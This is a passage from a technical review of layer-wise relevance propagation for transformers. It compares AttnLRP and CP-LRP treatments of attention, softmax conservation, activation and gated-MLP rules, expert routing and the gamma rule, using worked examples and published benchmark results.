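Holding the attention weights constant is easier to defend if the AH-rule is only meant to show which tokens supplied the content of a head's output, given where the head read. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) separates a head into two parts. The query-key circuit sets how much each position reads from every other position, and the output-value circuit determines what a token contributes once a position reads from it. With the attention weights given, a source token's effect on the head's output depends on that token alone. The AH-rule divides the output among these source tokens. Its answer for "Sally" is correct in this narrower sense, and it would be useful to someone who wants to know where in a long document a model found a name.

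Conservation also makes it hard to give the query credit. Any share it receives has to come out of the 0.762 that the tokens now divide among themselves, and the arithmetic does not determine how large that share should be. Setting the query to 0 brings the output to 0, but so does setting both tokens to 0, so the whole amount could be credited to either the query or the tokens.

Kamath and colleagues avoid this conflict by using two separate analyses. The first holds the attention weights constant and traces what a head moved. The second splits each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one on the query side and one on the key side. These contributions add up to the score, not the logit, and they do not fully explain the attention weight, which also depends on the scores of all the competing positions.

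Achtibat and colleagues instead pass part of the relevance through the softmax to the queries and keys. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) compares both approaches with the effect of removing one token at a time.

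## Sending relevance through the softmax to queries and keys

AttnLRP assigns some relevance to queries and keys by treating the attention weights as inputs that contribute to the head's output, instead of as constants. Relevance then passes back through the product of weights and values, the softmax, and the product of queries and keys. Achtibat and colleagues derive a rule for each of these three operations.

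### From a head's output to its queries and keys

Coordinate p of the output at reading position j is a sum over the source positions i:

O_jp = Σ_i A_ji V_ip

The linear rule divides the relevance of O_jp among the terms of this sum in proportion to their size. Each term is a weight times a value, and the uniform rule gives half of the term's relevance to each factor. The weight A_ji collects its halves from all the coordinates:

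R(A_ji) = Σ_p [A_ji V_ip / (2 O_jp)] R(O_jp)

The value V_ip receives the other half of each product's relevance, summed over all reading positions. Without the 2, each factor would receive the full relevance of the product and the total would double, as it did for x₁x₂ under gradient×input.

Achtibat and colleagues derive the equal split in two ways. One is a Taylor expansion at the input, with the remainder divided equally between the factors. The other is the Shapley value, which averages what each factor adds over all possible orders of introducing them. A product stays at zero until its last factor is introduced, and each of the N factors is last equally often, so each gets a 1/N share.

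The weights' half then passes through the softmax. For one reading position, let x_i be the attention scores, s_i the weights and R_i the relevance that arrived at weight i. The rule is

R(x_i) = x_i (R_i − s_i Σ_j R_j)

The subtracted term appears because raising one score lowers all the other weights. Arras and colleagues point out that this rule is gradient×input for the softmax, so an implementation can leave that layer unchanged. They get the uniform rule by computing half of each product normally and detaching the other half, which keeps the forward value and halves the gradient.

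Each score is a dot product of a query and a key. AttnLRP divides the score's relevance among the terms of the dot product, then splits each term's share equally between the query and the key.

The scalar head from the previous section had tokens 1 and −1, a query of 1, weights of 0.881 and 0.119, and an output of 0.762. The uniform rule assigns relevance of 0.440 and −0.060 to the two values and the same amounts to the two weights, so the weights receive 0.381 in total. The softmax rule converts the weights' relevance into 0.105 for each score. Half of each score's relevance goes to that token's key, and the other half goes to the query.

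| Treatment | Token 1 | Token −1 | Query | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | 1.091 | 0.091 | 0.420 | 1.60 |
| Attention weights constant | 0.881 | −0.119 | 0 | 0.762 |
| AttnLRP | 0.493 | −0.007 | 0.105 | 0.591 |

The query now receives a quarter of the relevance that gradient×input gives it. But the total relevance is 0.171 less than the output, all of it lost in the softmax.

When a head puts nearly all its attention on one token, AttnLRP, like the ordinary gradient, assigns almost no relevance to the queries and keys. With a query of 5, the query's relevance is again below 0.001. The values still receive only half of the head's relevance, so about half is lost. If an induction head attends almost entirely to "Sally", AttnLRP would pass little of the head's relevance to the "Aunt" that directed its attention there.

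### Why the softmax gets a bias term

Ali and colleagues wanted the explanation of a nonlinear layer to conserve relevance strictly, with no bias term to absorb any of it. Achtibat and colleagues agree for normalization and products, which return zero when their inputs are zero, but not for the softmax, which returns weights of 1/N when given N scores of zero. A linear layer with nonzero output at zero input has a bias, and in LRP the bias absorbs part of the relevance, so they argue that the explanation of the softmax should include a bias term too.

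Copying a token's relevance to its score, or spreading the remainder of the expansion equally over the scores, also causes the same division by zero as in layer normalization when a score is exactly 0. A token with that score can still have a sizable weight and so receive relevance. Achtibat and colleagues tried both options on Llama 2-7B with a passage about Mount Everest and a question about the height climbers reached in 1922. Relevances reached magnitudes of 10¹⁵, and the heatmaps looked like noise. With AttnLRP or constant weights, the relevances stayed between −4 and 4. Another option is to leave out the remainder and rescale the other terms, but this can flip the sign of the scores.

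How much relevance may the bias take? Suppose the scores are 2 and 0, so the weights are again 0.881 and 0.119, and a relevance of 1 arrives at the first weight and none at the second. The rule gives

R(x₁) = 2 × (1 − 0.881) = 0.238

R(x₂) = 0 × (0 − 0.119) = 0

The softmax passes on 0.238 of the first weight's relevance and absorbs 0.762. A true bias of 1/2 would account for 0.5/0.881, or 57%, of that relevance. The remaining 19 percentage points are approximation error, which the derivation counts as part of the bias. The gap widens as attention sharpens. With scores of 10 and 0, the softmax passes on less than 0.001, although the softmax of two zeros is still 1/2. The nonzero output at zero input therefore justifies a bias term, but a smaller one than the derivation uses.

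### Whether the softmax rule conserves relevance

The literature is inconsistent on this. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* describes AttnLRP's rules as conserving relevance locally, and a general taxonomy, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), has LRP satisfying conservation by construction. Arras and colleagues write that the softmax step does not conserve it. Adding up the rule over all the scores settles the matter:

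Σ_i R(x_i) = Σ_i (x_i − x̄) R_i, with x̄ = Σ_i s_i x_i

The rule multiplies the relevance at each weight by the gap between that token's score and the weighted average score. Conservation would require these gaps to average 1, which happens only by chance. For scores of 2 and 0, the weighted average is 1.762 and the gaps are 0.238 and −1.762. A relevance of 1 at the second weight becomes −1.762, which is larger in magnitude and has the opposite sign. Arras and colleagues are right that the rule does not conserve relevance. Counting the remainder as an extra input makes the totals match, but any rule conserves relevance under that convention.

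The loss is large in a full network. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) found that the softmax rule kept 0.29 of the relevance in vision transformers, while constant attention weights kept 0.82. Biases and stabilizers elsewhere in the network probably account for most of the 0.18 lost with constant weights. They chose constant weights for their method, even though the softmax rule located objects better on one of their models.

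Under this rule, adding the same constant to both scores changes how relevance is split between them, even though the attention weights stay the same. For example, adding 1 gives scores of 3 and 1, and the shares become 3 × 0.119 = 0.358 and 1 × (0 − 0.119) = −0.119, instead of 0.238 and 0. The total doesn't change because it depends only on the difference between the scores.

A bias in the key projection adds the same offset to every score at a reading position, but it doesn't change the token relevances because the linear rule later assigns the bias its own share of relevance. If the offset instead comes from a component shared by all the tokens' vectors, the tokens receive spurious relevance through their keys, positive for some and negative for others.

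### Tests on Llama 2 and Mixtral

AttnLRP may still rank tokens better, and Achtibat and colleagues report that it does. They tested Llama 2-7B on classifying IMDB reviews, using a linear classifier trained on top of the frozen model, and on predicting the next word in Wikipedia articles. They zeroed the token embeddings one at a time, once from most to least relevant and once in the reverse order, and recorded the logit after each step. With a good ranking, the logit drops quickly in the first run and slowly in the second, so the score is the area between the two curves.

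AttnLRP scored 2.50 on IMDB against 1.72 for CP-LRP, and 10.93 on Wikipedia against 7.85. Gradient×input scored 0.12 on IMDB and 0.18 on Wikipedia, barely better than random. A method that multiplies the attention matrices together, each weighted by its gradient, scored 9.79 on Wikipedia, also above CP-LRP.

They also tested both methods on Mixtral 8x7B, which routes each token to a few of its expert MLPs, as it answered questions about passages from the SQuAD dataset. They counted how often the most relevant token was inside the annotated answer, which was 96% of the time with AttnLRP and 50% with CP-LRP. This measure assumes that the model relies only on the words in the answer, which they concede is not entirely accurate.

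These comparisons are not tests of the softmax rule alone, because the two methods also differ in the MLP. An ablation that swapped in AttnLRP's rules one kind of layer at a time separates the effects:

| Rules | IMDB | Wikipedia | Mixtral, top token in answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP throughout | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 |
| AttnLRP in attention | 2.09 | 9.49 | 0.70 |
| … and in gated MLPs | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.78 |
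| … and in expert routing | – | – | 0.96 |

Attention accounts for about half of the gain in each column. That is still a real improvement, but a much smaller one than the jump from 0.50 to 0.96 suggests. The question-answering model Flan-T5-XL has neither gated MLPs nor routing in this ablation, so there the attention rules are the only difference, and they raised the score from 0.90 to 0.94. (In vision transformers, the two methods are nearly tied once both use a rule that suppresses noise in the linear layers.)

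When Arras and colleagues tested how well the methods find a verb's grammatical subject, CP-LRP did better than AttnLRP on GPT-2, so AttnLRP's lead does not extend to every model.

### The same function with different shares

Implementation invariance requires that two networks that compute the same function get the same explanation. Earlier work had shown that LRP can violate this requirement in networks with rectified units or batch normalization. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* proves that AttnLRP's rule for products also violates it.

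The product x₁x₂x₃, with values 2, 3 and 4, is enough to prove that splitting relevance equally between two factors gives results that depend on the order of multiplication. If a network computes (x₁x₂)x₃, the output of 24 is split into 12 for x₃ and 12 for x₁x₂, which is then split into 6 each for x₁ and x₂. If it computes x₁(x₂x₃), x₁ receives 12 and the other two receive 6 each. Both networks compute the same function with the same output and gradients, and setting any one factor to zero would lower the output by 24 in either.

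The problem comes from applying the rule to two factors at a time. Achtibat and colleagues' own proposition gives each of N factors 1/N of the relevance, so treating the triple product as one operation would give 8 to each factor, however the product is bracketed. Attention is also a nested product, of queries, keys and values. AttnLRP splits off the value first, so the value gets half, although nothing about the function justifies giving it a larger share. The query and the key can get at most a quarter each, less whatever the softmax absorbs.

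In standard attention, one can't move the brackets because the softmax comes between the two products. Linear attention omits the softmax, so (QKᵀ)V and Q(KᵀV) are equal. The same paper trained a linear attention network on small images of handwritten digits, to 85% accuracy, and ran it in both forms with the same weights. AttnLRP's pixel relevances for the two forms correlated at 0.79. Their correlations with the effect of removing single pixels were 0.07 and −0.07, so neither set of relevances was useful for predicting that effect.

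Invariance does not guarantee good attributions. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one, gave identical results for both forms, but their correlation with the removal effects was −0.37. Holding the attention weights constant does not avoid the problem either, because Q(KᵀV) never computes attention weights. The analyst still has to choose which factor to treat as the gate, and in standard attention the softmax makes that choice look more natural than it is.

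### Leave-one-out and the perturbation curves

The paper's main experiment compares the two methods with leave-one-out in BERT, using short movie reviews from SST and longer ones from IMDB. For each review, it masks one token at a time, records the change in the predicted class's logit, and correlates these changes with the relevances. It also measures the gap between the two perturbation curves, much as Achtibat and colleagues did.

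| Method | SST, correlation with leave-one-out | SST, curve gap | IMDB, correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB, curve gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0.78 | 1 | 3.14 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On SST, constant weights more than double the correlation with leave-one-out but have a slightly smaller curve gap. On IMDB, the correlations are nearly equal and constant weights have the larger curve gap, the reverse of the Llama 2 result on that dataset.

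In the first row, leave-one-out scores do no better on the perturbation curves than either LRP method, and on IMDB they do far worse, so the two measures assess different things. Leave-one-out removes one token and keeps all the others. If a review contains both "great" and "superb", and either is enough to make the model call it positive, removing one changes little, so both words get leave-one-out scores near zero. For a perturbation curve, tokens are removed one after another, and the logit falls once both words are gone, which favors a method that ranks both high. Such overlaps are common in long reviews. A correlation also depends on how large the relevances are, whereas the curves depend only on their order.

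Another difference on IMDB is that the curves remove blocks of 16 neighboring tokens to save computation, while the correlations still use single tokens. The curves therefore do not show mistakes within a block.

The way of removing a token may matter as much. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* masks the token, which takes it out of the attention layer and lets the other weights grow to fill the gap. Achtibat and colleagues set its embedding to zero, which leaves a token in place that still draws some attention. In the scalar head, the two choices give different answers:

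| | Token 1 | Token −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in output when masked | 1.762 | −0.238 |
| Drop in output when set to zero | 1.031 | 0.031 |
| Relevance with constant weights | 0.881 | −0.119 |
| Relevance under AttnLRP | 0.493 | −0.007 |

In this example, holding the attention weights constant gives exactly half the masking effects, while AttnLRP is closer to the proportions that zeroing produces. The exact match is a coincidence of the symmetric values, and a real network has many layers between the embedding and the logit. But the example makes it plausible that each method did well partly because its test used a form of token removal that favored it. Testing both methods with both kinds of removal on the same model would show how much this matters.

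An ablation by layer narrows down where the disagreement on SST arises. It starts from AttnLRP and holds the attention weights constant in some of BERT's 12 layers, leaving the softmax rule in the others. Changing only layer 10 raises the correlation with leave-one-out from 0.22 to 0.32, the largest gain from any single layer, while changing either layer 1 or layer 12 alone has no effect. Changing layers 7 to 12 together raises the correlation to 0.55, slightly more than the 0.52 from changing all 12.

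The pattern is different on IMDB, where holding the weights constant in the first seven to nine layers raises the correlation from 0.25 to 0.30, but doing so in only the last two layers lowers it to 0.20. Holding them constant in those two layers still improves the curve gap, from 6.36 to 6.67. Measured by correlation, the softmax rule therefore hurts in the middle layers on both datasets, while its effect in the last layers depends on the dataset and the measure.

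A mixture of AttnLRP and CP-LRP beat both methods on SST. With the softmax rule in layer 1 and constant attention weights in all other layers, the curve gap was 0.98, compared with 0.83 for AttnLRP and 0.79 for CP-LRP. On IMDB, the same mixture scored 6.76, almost the same as CP-LRP, so this evidence is too weak to recommend it.

The paper offers two explanations for why the softmax rule would hurt. The first is that the softmax returns uniform weights even without any evidence, and LRP then spreads relevance evenly over tokens that contributed nothing. This does not fit the formula, which multiplies by the score and so returns zero for a score of zero. The second explanation is more convincing: the slope at the input can be a very poor estimate of the effect of removing a token. Suppose two scores are both 10, so that each weight is 0.5, and a relevance of 1 arrives at the first weight.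 The rule assigns 5 to the first score and −5 to the second, but lowering the first score to 0 can remove at most the first weight, which carried a relevance of 1.

### Relevance for positions

Relevance that reaches the queries and keys also reaches the part of the model that encodes word order. Attention alone treats its input as an unordered set, so transformers add information about each token's position. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) argue that an explanation should give this information its own share of the relevance. Their method, PA-LRP, builds on AttnLRP and treats each input as a pair of a token and its position.

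The simplest case is a model that adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding. This is a sum, so the linear rule divides the relevance between token and position as it does at a residual addition. The same rule applies to the original transformer's sine and cosine position vectors because they can be treated as a fixed table.

Llama and many other recent models instead use rotary encoding, which rotates every query and key by angles that grow with the token's position. This happens in every layer, so PA-LRP tracks positional relevance separately for each layer. Within a layer, a token's rotation receives half the relevance of its rotated query plus half that of its rotated key, following the uniform rule for products.

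ALiBi, another scheme, shifts each attention score by an amount proportional to the distance between the two tokens. PA-LRP divides the score's relevance between the content and this shift, and then divides the shift's part between the two positions, since the distance is one position minus the other. That last step behaves badly. For tokens at positions 1,001 and 1,000, the distance is 1, so the positions receive 1,001 and −1,000 times the relevance of the shift. (The published formula omits the minus sign, without which the shares would not even sum correctly.)

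Bakish and colleagues present all this as a repair of conservation. Their measurements support this for position vectors at the input, which held 17%, 22% and 9% of the relevance in three sizes of the vision transformer DeiT. A heatmap of the tokens alone leaves that share out. Whether the share counts as lost is the same question that biases raise, because a position vector is also a constant that does not depend on the text.

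The proof fails for rotary encoding. It assumes that AttnLRP's token relevances already sum to the output, then adds the positional shares and concludes that the new total also equals the output. Both can be true only if the positional shares sum to zero. The assumption is also false, because the softmax rule doesn't conserve relevance. The final scores include only the positive parts of each share, so they wouldn't sum to the output even if every earlier rule were exact.

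Bakish and colleagues also argue that standard LRP is unfaithful using a constructed model whose query, key and value weights are all zero, leaving only ALiBi's distances and a constant b in the values. Standard LRP gives both tokens a relevance of zero. But they compute the model's output without a softmax. With a softmax, the attention weights sum to 1 and the output is b regardless of the positions, so zero is the correct relevance.

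The gains over AttnLRP are consistent but mostly small. On Llama 2-7B fine-tuned for IMDB, the area under the perturbation curve rose from 0.779 with AttnLRP to 0.796. On Llama 3-8B, it rose from 0.365 to 0.377 for multiple-choice questions and from 0.559 to 0.562 for next-word prediction. The IMDB gain depends on adding up positive shares layer by layer. Without this step, the score was 0.759, below AttnLRP's.

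More surprisingly, the positional scores do well on their own, with 0.771 on IMDB and 0.374 on the multiple-choice questions, where they beat AttnLRP. Bakish and colleagues take this as evidence that position carries a large part of the signal. But the rule for rotary encoding gives the rotation half of whatever relevance the query and key received, even in a head that matches tokens purely by content and ignores their distance. What they call positional relevance in Llama therefore measures how much a token's queries and keys counted across all layers, and its good scores may be due more to tracing relevance to queries and keys than to word order.

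## Activation functions, gated products and linear layers in the MLP

An activation function takes one number and returns one number, so a rule that conserves relevance must pass all the relevance at the output to the input. This is the identity rule, which Achtibat and colleagues use for every operation with a single input and a single output. The linear layer before the activation then divides the neuron's relevance among its inputs.

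### A ratio in place of the derivative

An ordinary gradient pass doesn't follow the identity rule unless the function's slope happens to fit. To make it fit, write the activation as its input times a gate,

g(z) = z · (g(z) / z)

and hold the ratio g(z)/z constant. The derivative is then the ratio, and multiplying it by z gives back g(z), so the input gets exactly the output's relevance. Gradient×input uses the true derivative g′(z) and gives the input z g′(z) / g(z) times the output's relevance.

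For ReLU, which returns z if it is positive and 0 otherwise, the ratio of output to input and the derivative are both 1 for positive z and 0 for negative z. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (Gibaru and Nyiri, 2026) shows that the basic LRP rule equals gradient×input throughout a network of ReLU and max-pooling units. The equality fails on ConvNeXt-Tiny, an image classifier whose hidden values take both signs.

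BERT and GPT-2 use GELU, which multiplies z by Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. GELU is slightly negative for negative inputs and approaches zero as they become more negative. In the table, the explained logit has a derivative of 1 with respect to the neuron's output, so the output's relevance is GELU(z). The identity rule passes on this amount.

| z | GELU(z) | Ratio | Derivative | Gradient×input |
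|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.996 | 0.999 | 1.012 | 3.036 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 0.841 | 1.083 | 1.083 |
| −1 | −0.159 | 0.159 | −0.083 | 0.083 |
| −2 | −0.046 | 0.023 | −0.085 | 0.170 |

At z = −1, the neuron contributes −0.159 to the logit, but gradient×input assigns it 0.083, which has the wrong sign. At z = −2, the sign is wrong again and the magnitude is almost four times too large.

For GELU, the gap between gradient×input and the identity rule is z²φ(z), where φ is the normal density. It peaks at 0.29, when z is about 1.4 or −1.4. For SiLU, which multiplies z by the logistic function σ(z), the gap is z²σ′(z) and peaks at 0.44. Both gaps approach zero for large inputs, so a strongly active neuron gets nearly the right share even without the identity rule, and the errors occur mainly in neurons with moderate inputs. Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) derived the SiLU formula in *MambaLRP*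 for Mamba, a state-space model that carries information between tokens with a recurrent state instead of attention.

In code, the rule is z · const(Φ(z)) for GELU and z · const(σ(z)) for SiLU, where const marks a detached factor. Neither form divides by z. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues gave the form for SiLU, and *RelP* lists both for transformers. Arras and colleagues proved the general version, z · const(g(z)/z), which needs an exception at z = 0. They set the output to a constant there, which loses no relevance because GELU and SiLU are both 0 at that point.

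Arras and colleagues report that early LRP implementations for transformers, including the one by Ali and colleagues, had rules inside the attention layers but none for the MLP's activation function, and that the first implementation for a complete transformer dates from 2023. The published gains from treating attention weights and normalization scales as constants were therefore measured on explanations computed without the identity rule.

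### What the ratio assumes

On a graph of the activation function, the ratio g(z)/z is the slope of the line from the origin to the point (z, g(z)), while the derivative is the slope of the curve at that point. The identity rule thus compares the neuron with the same neuron at z = 0. DecompX, which propagates one vector per token forward through the network, also uses the line from the origin, while Kobayashi and colleagues use integrated gradients.

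The identity rule works cleanly only if g(0) = 0. A sigmoid returns 0.5 at zero, so a neuron with z = 0.01 can have a sizable output and a sizable relevance. The linear layer below then divides that relevance by 0.01, which produces the same explosion as in the softmax. Achtibat and colleagues gave the softmax a bias term for this reason, and a softmax over two tokens is a sigmoid of the difference between their scores. By their argument, the identity rule should not cover sigmoids, although their definition includes them.

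Even for GELU, zero is often an odd baseline, because a neuron's bias determines where it switches on. Suppose a neuron receives 1 from a token and has a bias of −2, so z = −1. With the ratio held at 0.159, the token's share is 0.159 and the bias's share is −0.317, which sum to the output of −0.159. Without the bias, the output would be 0.841. The bias therefore lowered the output by 1.0, about three times its share, mostly by reducing the ratio from 0.841 to 0.159, which the rule does not count.

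The token's share is also a misleading guide to the effect of removing it. Without the token, z = −2 and the output is −0.046, so the token's presence lowered the output by 0.113. The ratio gives it a positive share of 0.159, while the ordinary gradient gives it −0.083, which is much closer. The gradient's sign is right for predicting the token's effect, though it was wrong for dividing up the neuron's output, because removing the token moves z to −2 rather than 0.

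An explanation with constant ratios also cannot show which tokens kept a neuron inactive. If two tokens contribute 3 and −4 to a ReLU neuron without a bias, z is −1, the output is 0, and neither token receives any relevance through this neuron. Yet without the second token, the neuron would output 3 and change the activations above it. The ordinary gradient has the same limitation, because the slope of ReLU is 0 for every negative z.

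### Gated MLPs

The MLPs in Llama and Mixtral use SwiGLU, which multiplies two branches, SiLU(W₁x) and W₂x, coordinate by coordinate. For example, if a neuron's first branch is 2 before the SiLU and its second branch is 1, the product is SiLU(2) × 1 ≈ 1.76.

| Treatment | First branch | Second branch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | 2.18 | 1.76 | 3.94 |
| Identity rule for the SiLU only | 1.76 | 1.76 | 3.52 |
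| Identity rule and half rule | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.76 |
| First branch constant | 0 | 1.76 | 1.76 |

Gradient×input counts the product once for each of its two branches, which doubles its relevance. The identity rule corrects the SiLU but not the doubling, which compounds with depth. In Llama-3.2-1B, the total relevance along routes that pass through the gated MLP in all 16 blocks is too large by a factor of 2¹⁶, or 65,536, while relevance that stays in the residual stream is not inflated. The doubling therefore changes the ranking of tokens as well as the size of their scores.

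The half rule, which is the uniform rule for two factors, restores the sum. Its detach form is

y = ½ab + const(½ab)

where a is the first branch after the SiLU and b is the second. Arras and colleagues trace the equal split to earlier work on LSTMs, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues introduced it for the gates in Mamba. The alternative, signal-take-all, is const(a) · b.

Both forms conserve relevance, so choosing between them requires a test. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared them in a 130-million-parameter Mamba model on movie reviews and in a vision version of Mamba on ImageNet photographs. Each score is the gap between the two perturbation curves, so higher is better.

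| Rules | SST-2 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| All rules, with the half rule for gates | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| Ordinary gradient through the SiLU | 1.943 | 4.618 |
| Ordinary gradient through the gated product | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| Gate constant | 1.577 | 3.592 |

Dropping the identity rule worsens results by only about 2%, which fits the small, bounded gap for SiLU. The gated product matters more. Holding the gate constant did worse than the ordinary gradient, even though the gradient doubles the relevance and the constant gate conserves it. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues attribute the half rule's advantage to preserving the gradient's direction. The half rule scales both branches by the same factor, while a constant gate discards everything that reached the output through the gate. Conservation evidently helped here, but not enough to make up for that loss.

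The layer-by-layer ablation on Llama 2, which has gated MLPs, supports the same conclusion. Switching the MLPs from a constant gate to the half rule accounted for about half of AttnLRP's lead over CP-LRP. The constant gate was not part of the original CP-LRP, because Ali and colleagues did not discuss gated MLPs. Achtibat and colleagues added it by analogy with attention. The half rule can also be combined with constant attention weights, as in *RelP*, so part of AttnLRP's lead on Llama 2 does not depend on its softmax rule.

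This reverses the result from LSTMs, where an equal split did much worse than signal-take-all. The difference is probably because either branch of a gated MLP can hold the content, since SiLU has no upper limit. Calling the first branch the gate is mostly a convention. In an LSTM, the gate is a sigmoid between 0 and 1, and in the addition task only the signal held the numbers to be added.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares RelP, which uses the identity and half rules, with a method that averages ordinary gradients between two prompts. For each example, the study took the 10% of MLP neurons that each method scored highest, then kept those that recurred in at least half of a task's examples. The two sets had a Jaccard overlap of 0.16, meaning that 16% of the neurons in at least one set were in both. The MLP rules are not the only cause of this difference, because the methods also treat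 attention and normalization differently. Still, a list of important neurons from one method is weak evidence about what the other would find.

### Routing between experts

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces one MLP with several, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. In Mixtral, the router scores all eight experts, keeps the two highest scores, and turns them into weights with a softmax. The layer's output is the weighted sum of the two chosen experts' outputs, so each term is again a product of a gate and a signal.

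Holding the routing weights constant sends all the relevance through the chosen experts. *Routing-Aware Explanations for Mixture of Experts Graph Models in Malware Detection* (2026) applies the same idea outside LRP by explaining each selected expert separately and averaging the explanations using the router's weights. If each expert's scores sum to its output, the averaged scores sum to the layer's output. The paper's optional step of rescaling each expert's scores to a common range would break this equality.

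AttnLRP instead gives half of each product's relevance to the routing weight and passes it through the softmax to the router. In the question-answering test on Mixtral, this step put the most relevant token inside the answer more often, and it helped more than the half rule in the experts' gated MLPs did. That half rule raised the overlap between all positively scored tokens and the answer from 0.53 to 0.57, and passing relevance to the router raised it further to 0.72.

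The relevance that reaches the router explains less than one might expect. The six rejected experts don't enter the softmax, so nothing in the explanation concerns why the router rejected them. It covers only how the weight was divided between the two winners. If a router of this design kept a single expert, its weight would always be 1, and the softmax rule would return

R(x) = x (R − 1 · R) = 0

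so the router's half of the relevance would disappear.

The selection itself is a jump, which no gradient can describe. Gibaru and Nyiri give an example with one input z and two experts, z + 1 for positive z and 2z − 1 for negative z. The output is 1.01 at z = 0.01 and −1.02 at z = −0.01. The slopes on either side predict a change of 0.02 to 0.04, but the actual change is 2.03. They extend the gradient to such points by allowing a set of values where no single value exists, so the output at the tie, z = 0, becomes the whole interval from −1 to 1. This makes the mathematics well defined but doesn't help with inputs near the tie, where the ordinary gradient exists and misses the jump. Their experiments use image classifiers without routing.

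Recent work on routers treats expert selection as a separate thing to explain. *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) includes a test on ordinary mixture-of-experts models that targets the boundary between the second- and third-ranked experts, which determines which experts are selected when a router keeps two. It adapts an existing method that splits the routing decision into contributions from earlier parts of the residual stream. The method recovered meaningful rankings of those parts, but gradient-based sensitivity was as good or better at predicting which interventions would matter most. The difference between two router scores changes smoothly, so gradients suit it much better than they suit the output after selection.

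*RouterInterp* (2026) also targets the router's selection. It uses the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden vector as a small number of active features. For each expert, it again uses an approximation to find the features whose removal would most affect whether the router selects that expert, then describes their combination in words. Neither method divides up the logit. As with attention, explaining both the content an expert supplied and why the router chose it takes two analyses.

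### The gamma rule for linear layers

The linear layers need no repair for conservation, but the basic rule can still give poor explanations when large terms cancel. The gamma rule reduces the cancellation by giving extra weight to the terms that agree with the neuron's sign. With z_ij = z_i w_ij for the terms of neuron j, and a superscript plus for keeping only positive ones, the rule for a neuron with a positive value is

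R_i = Σ_j [ (z_ij + γ z_ij⁺) / (z_j + γ Σ_k z_kj⁺) ] R_j

When a neuron's value is negative, its negative terms get the extra weight. The neuron in the earlier example has terms 6 and −5.99 and a relevance of 2.

| Rule | Term 6 | Term −5.99 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 1,200 | −1,198 | 2 |
| Stabilizer ε = 0.1 | 109 | −109 | 0.18 |
| γ = 0.05 | 40.6 | −38.6 | 2 |
| γ = 0.25 | 9.9 | −7.9 | 2 |
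| γ → ∞ | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Unlike the stabilizer, γ shrinks the shares without absorbing relevance. In the limit of large γ, only positive terms count. Arras and colleagues give a detach form for this limit, z⁺ · const(z/z⁺), where z⁺ is the sum of the positive terms (including the bias if it is positive). Its practical advantage is that there is no γ to tune.

The γ rule makes counterevidence look weaker than it was. If a neuron has terms 6 and −2 and a relevance of 2, the basic rule gives its inputs 3 and −1, while γ = 0.25 gives them 2.73 and −0.73. Both splits conserve relevance, but only the basic rule divides it in proportion to the actual terms. A small γ, or none, is therefore better for measuring how strongly a token counted against an answer.

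This distortion can be worth accepting because it reduces noise. In deep networks, gradients can change sharply between almost identical inputs, an effect called gradient shattering. The basic rule inherits these changes, and if it sends large amounts of opposite sign along different paths, a small error in either can exceed the signal. Gibaru and Nyiri measured this sensitivity in VGG-16, a convolutional network with ReLU units. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 changed the basic rule's heatmap by 1.5%, compared with 0.06% to 0.11% for the other rules they tested. When a ReLU unit switches on or off, scores can jump under the basic rule but change continuously under the positive-terms rule.

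### Which rule matters most in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats them as tokens. Achtibat and colleagues found that its heatmaps were noisy under the basic rule, while those of language models were sparse and clean. They suspect this is because text is discrete, but did not test it. After searching over settings, they chose γ = 0.25 for the convolution that processes the patches and γ = 0.05 for the linear layers outside attention. For the projections inside the attention layers, they kept the basic rule with a stabilizer.

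They scored the methods on 3,200 ImageNet photographs by setting pixels to zero and measuring the gap between the two perturbation curves.

| Model | CP-LRP | CP-LRP with gamma rule | AttnLRP with gamma rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 2.53 | 6.06 | 6.19 |
| ViT-L-16 | 4.96 | 6.97 | 7.17 |
| ViT-L-32 | 4.07 | 5.99 | 6.06 |

On ViT-B-16, applying the gamma rule to the linear layers adds 3.53 points to CP-LRP, and replacing CP-LRP's treatment of attention with AttnLRP's adds another 0.13. The gamma rule therefore accounts for 96% of the total gain. The larger models show the same pattern, with gains of about 2 points from the gamma rule and at most 0.2 from AttnLRP's treatment of attention. Comparing only plain CP-LRP with the final version of AttnLRP would have made the softmax rule seem responsible for the gain.

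The comparison has no score for AttnLRP without the gamma rule, so it can't show how well the softmax rule performs amid the noise. But where speed matters, Achtibat and colleagues recommend holding the attention weights constant and keeping the gamma rule in the linear layers.

Without the gamma rule, CP-LRP also scored lower on ViT-B-16 than KernelSHAP, which scored 4.71. KernelSHAP fits a simple additive model to the network's outputs for altered copies of each image, in this case 2,000, without using the network's internals. On the larger ViT-L-16, plain CP-LRP scored 4.96 and KernelSHAP scored 4.35.

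Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found no visible benefit from the gamma rule in their language models and only a slight one in Vision Mamba, so it would be too simple to conclude that images need the rule and text doesn't. In Vision Mamba, the score was 4.684 with the basic rule everywhere. Using the gamma rule in the convolutions alone raised it to 4.715, but using it in the input and output projections as well lowered it to 4.196. They tried only γ = 0.25, five times the value that worked in the linear layers of vision transformers, so a smaller γ might have lowered the score less.

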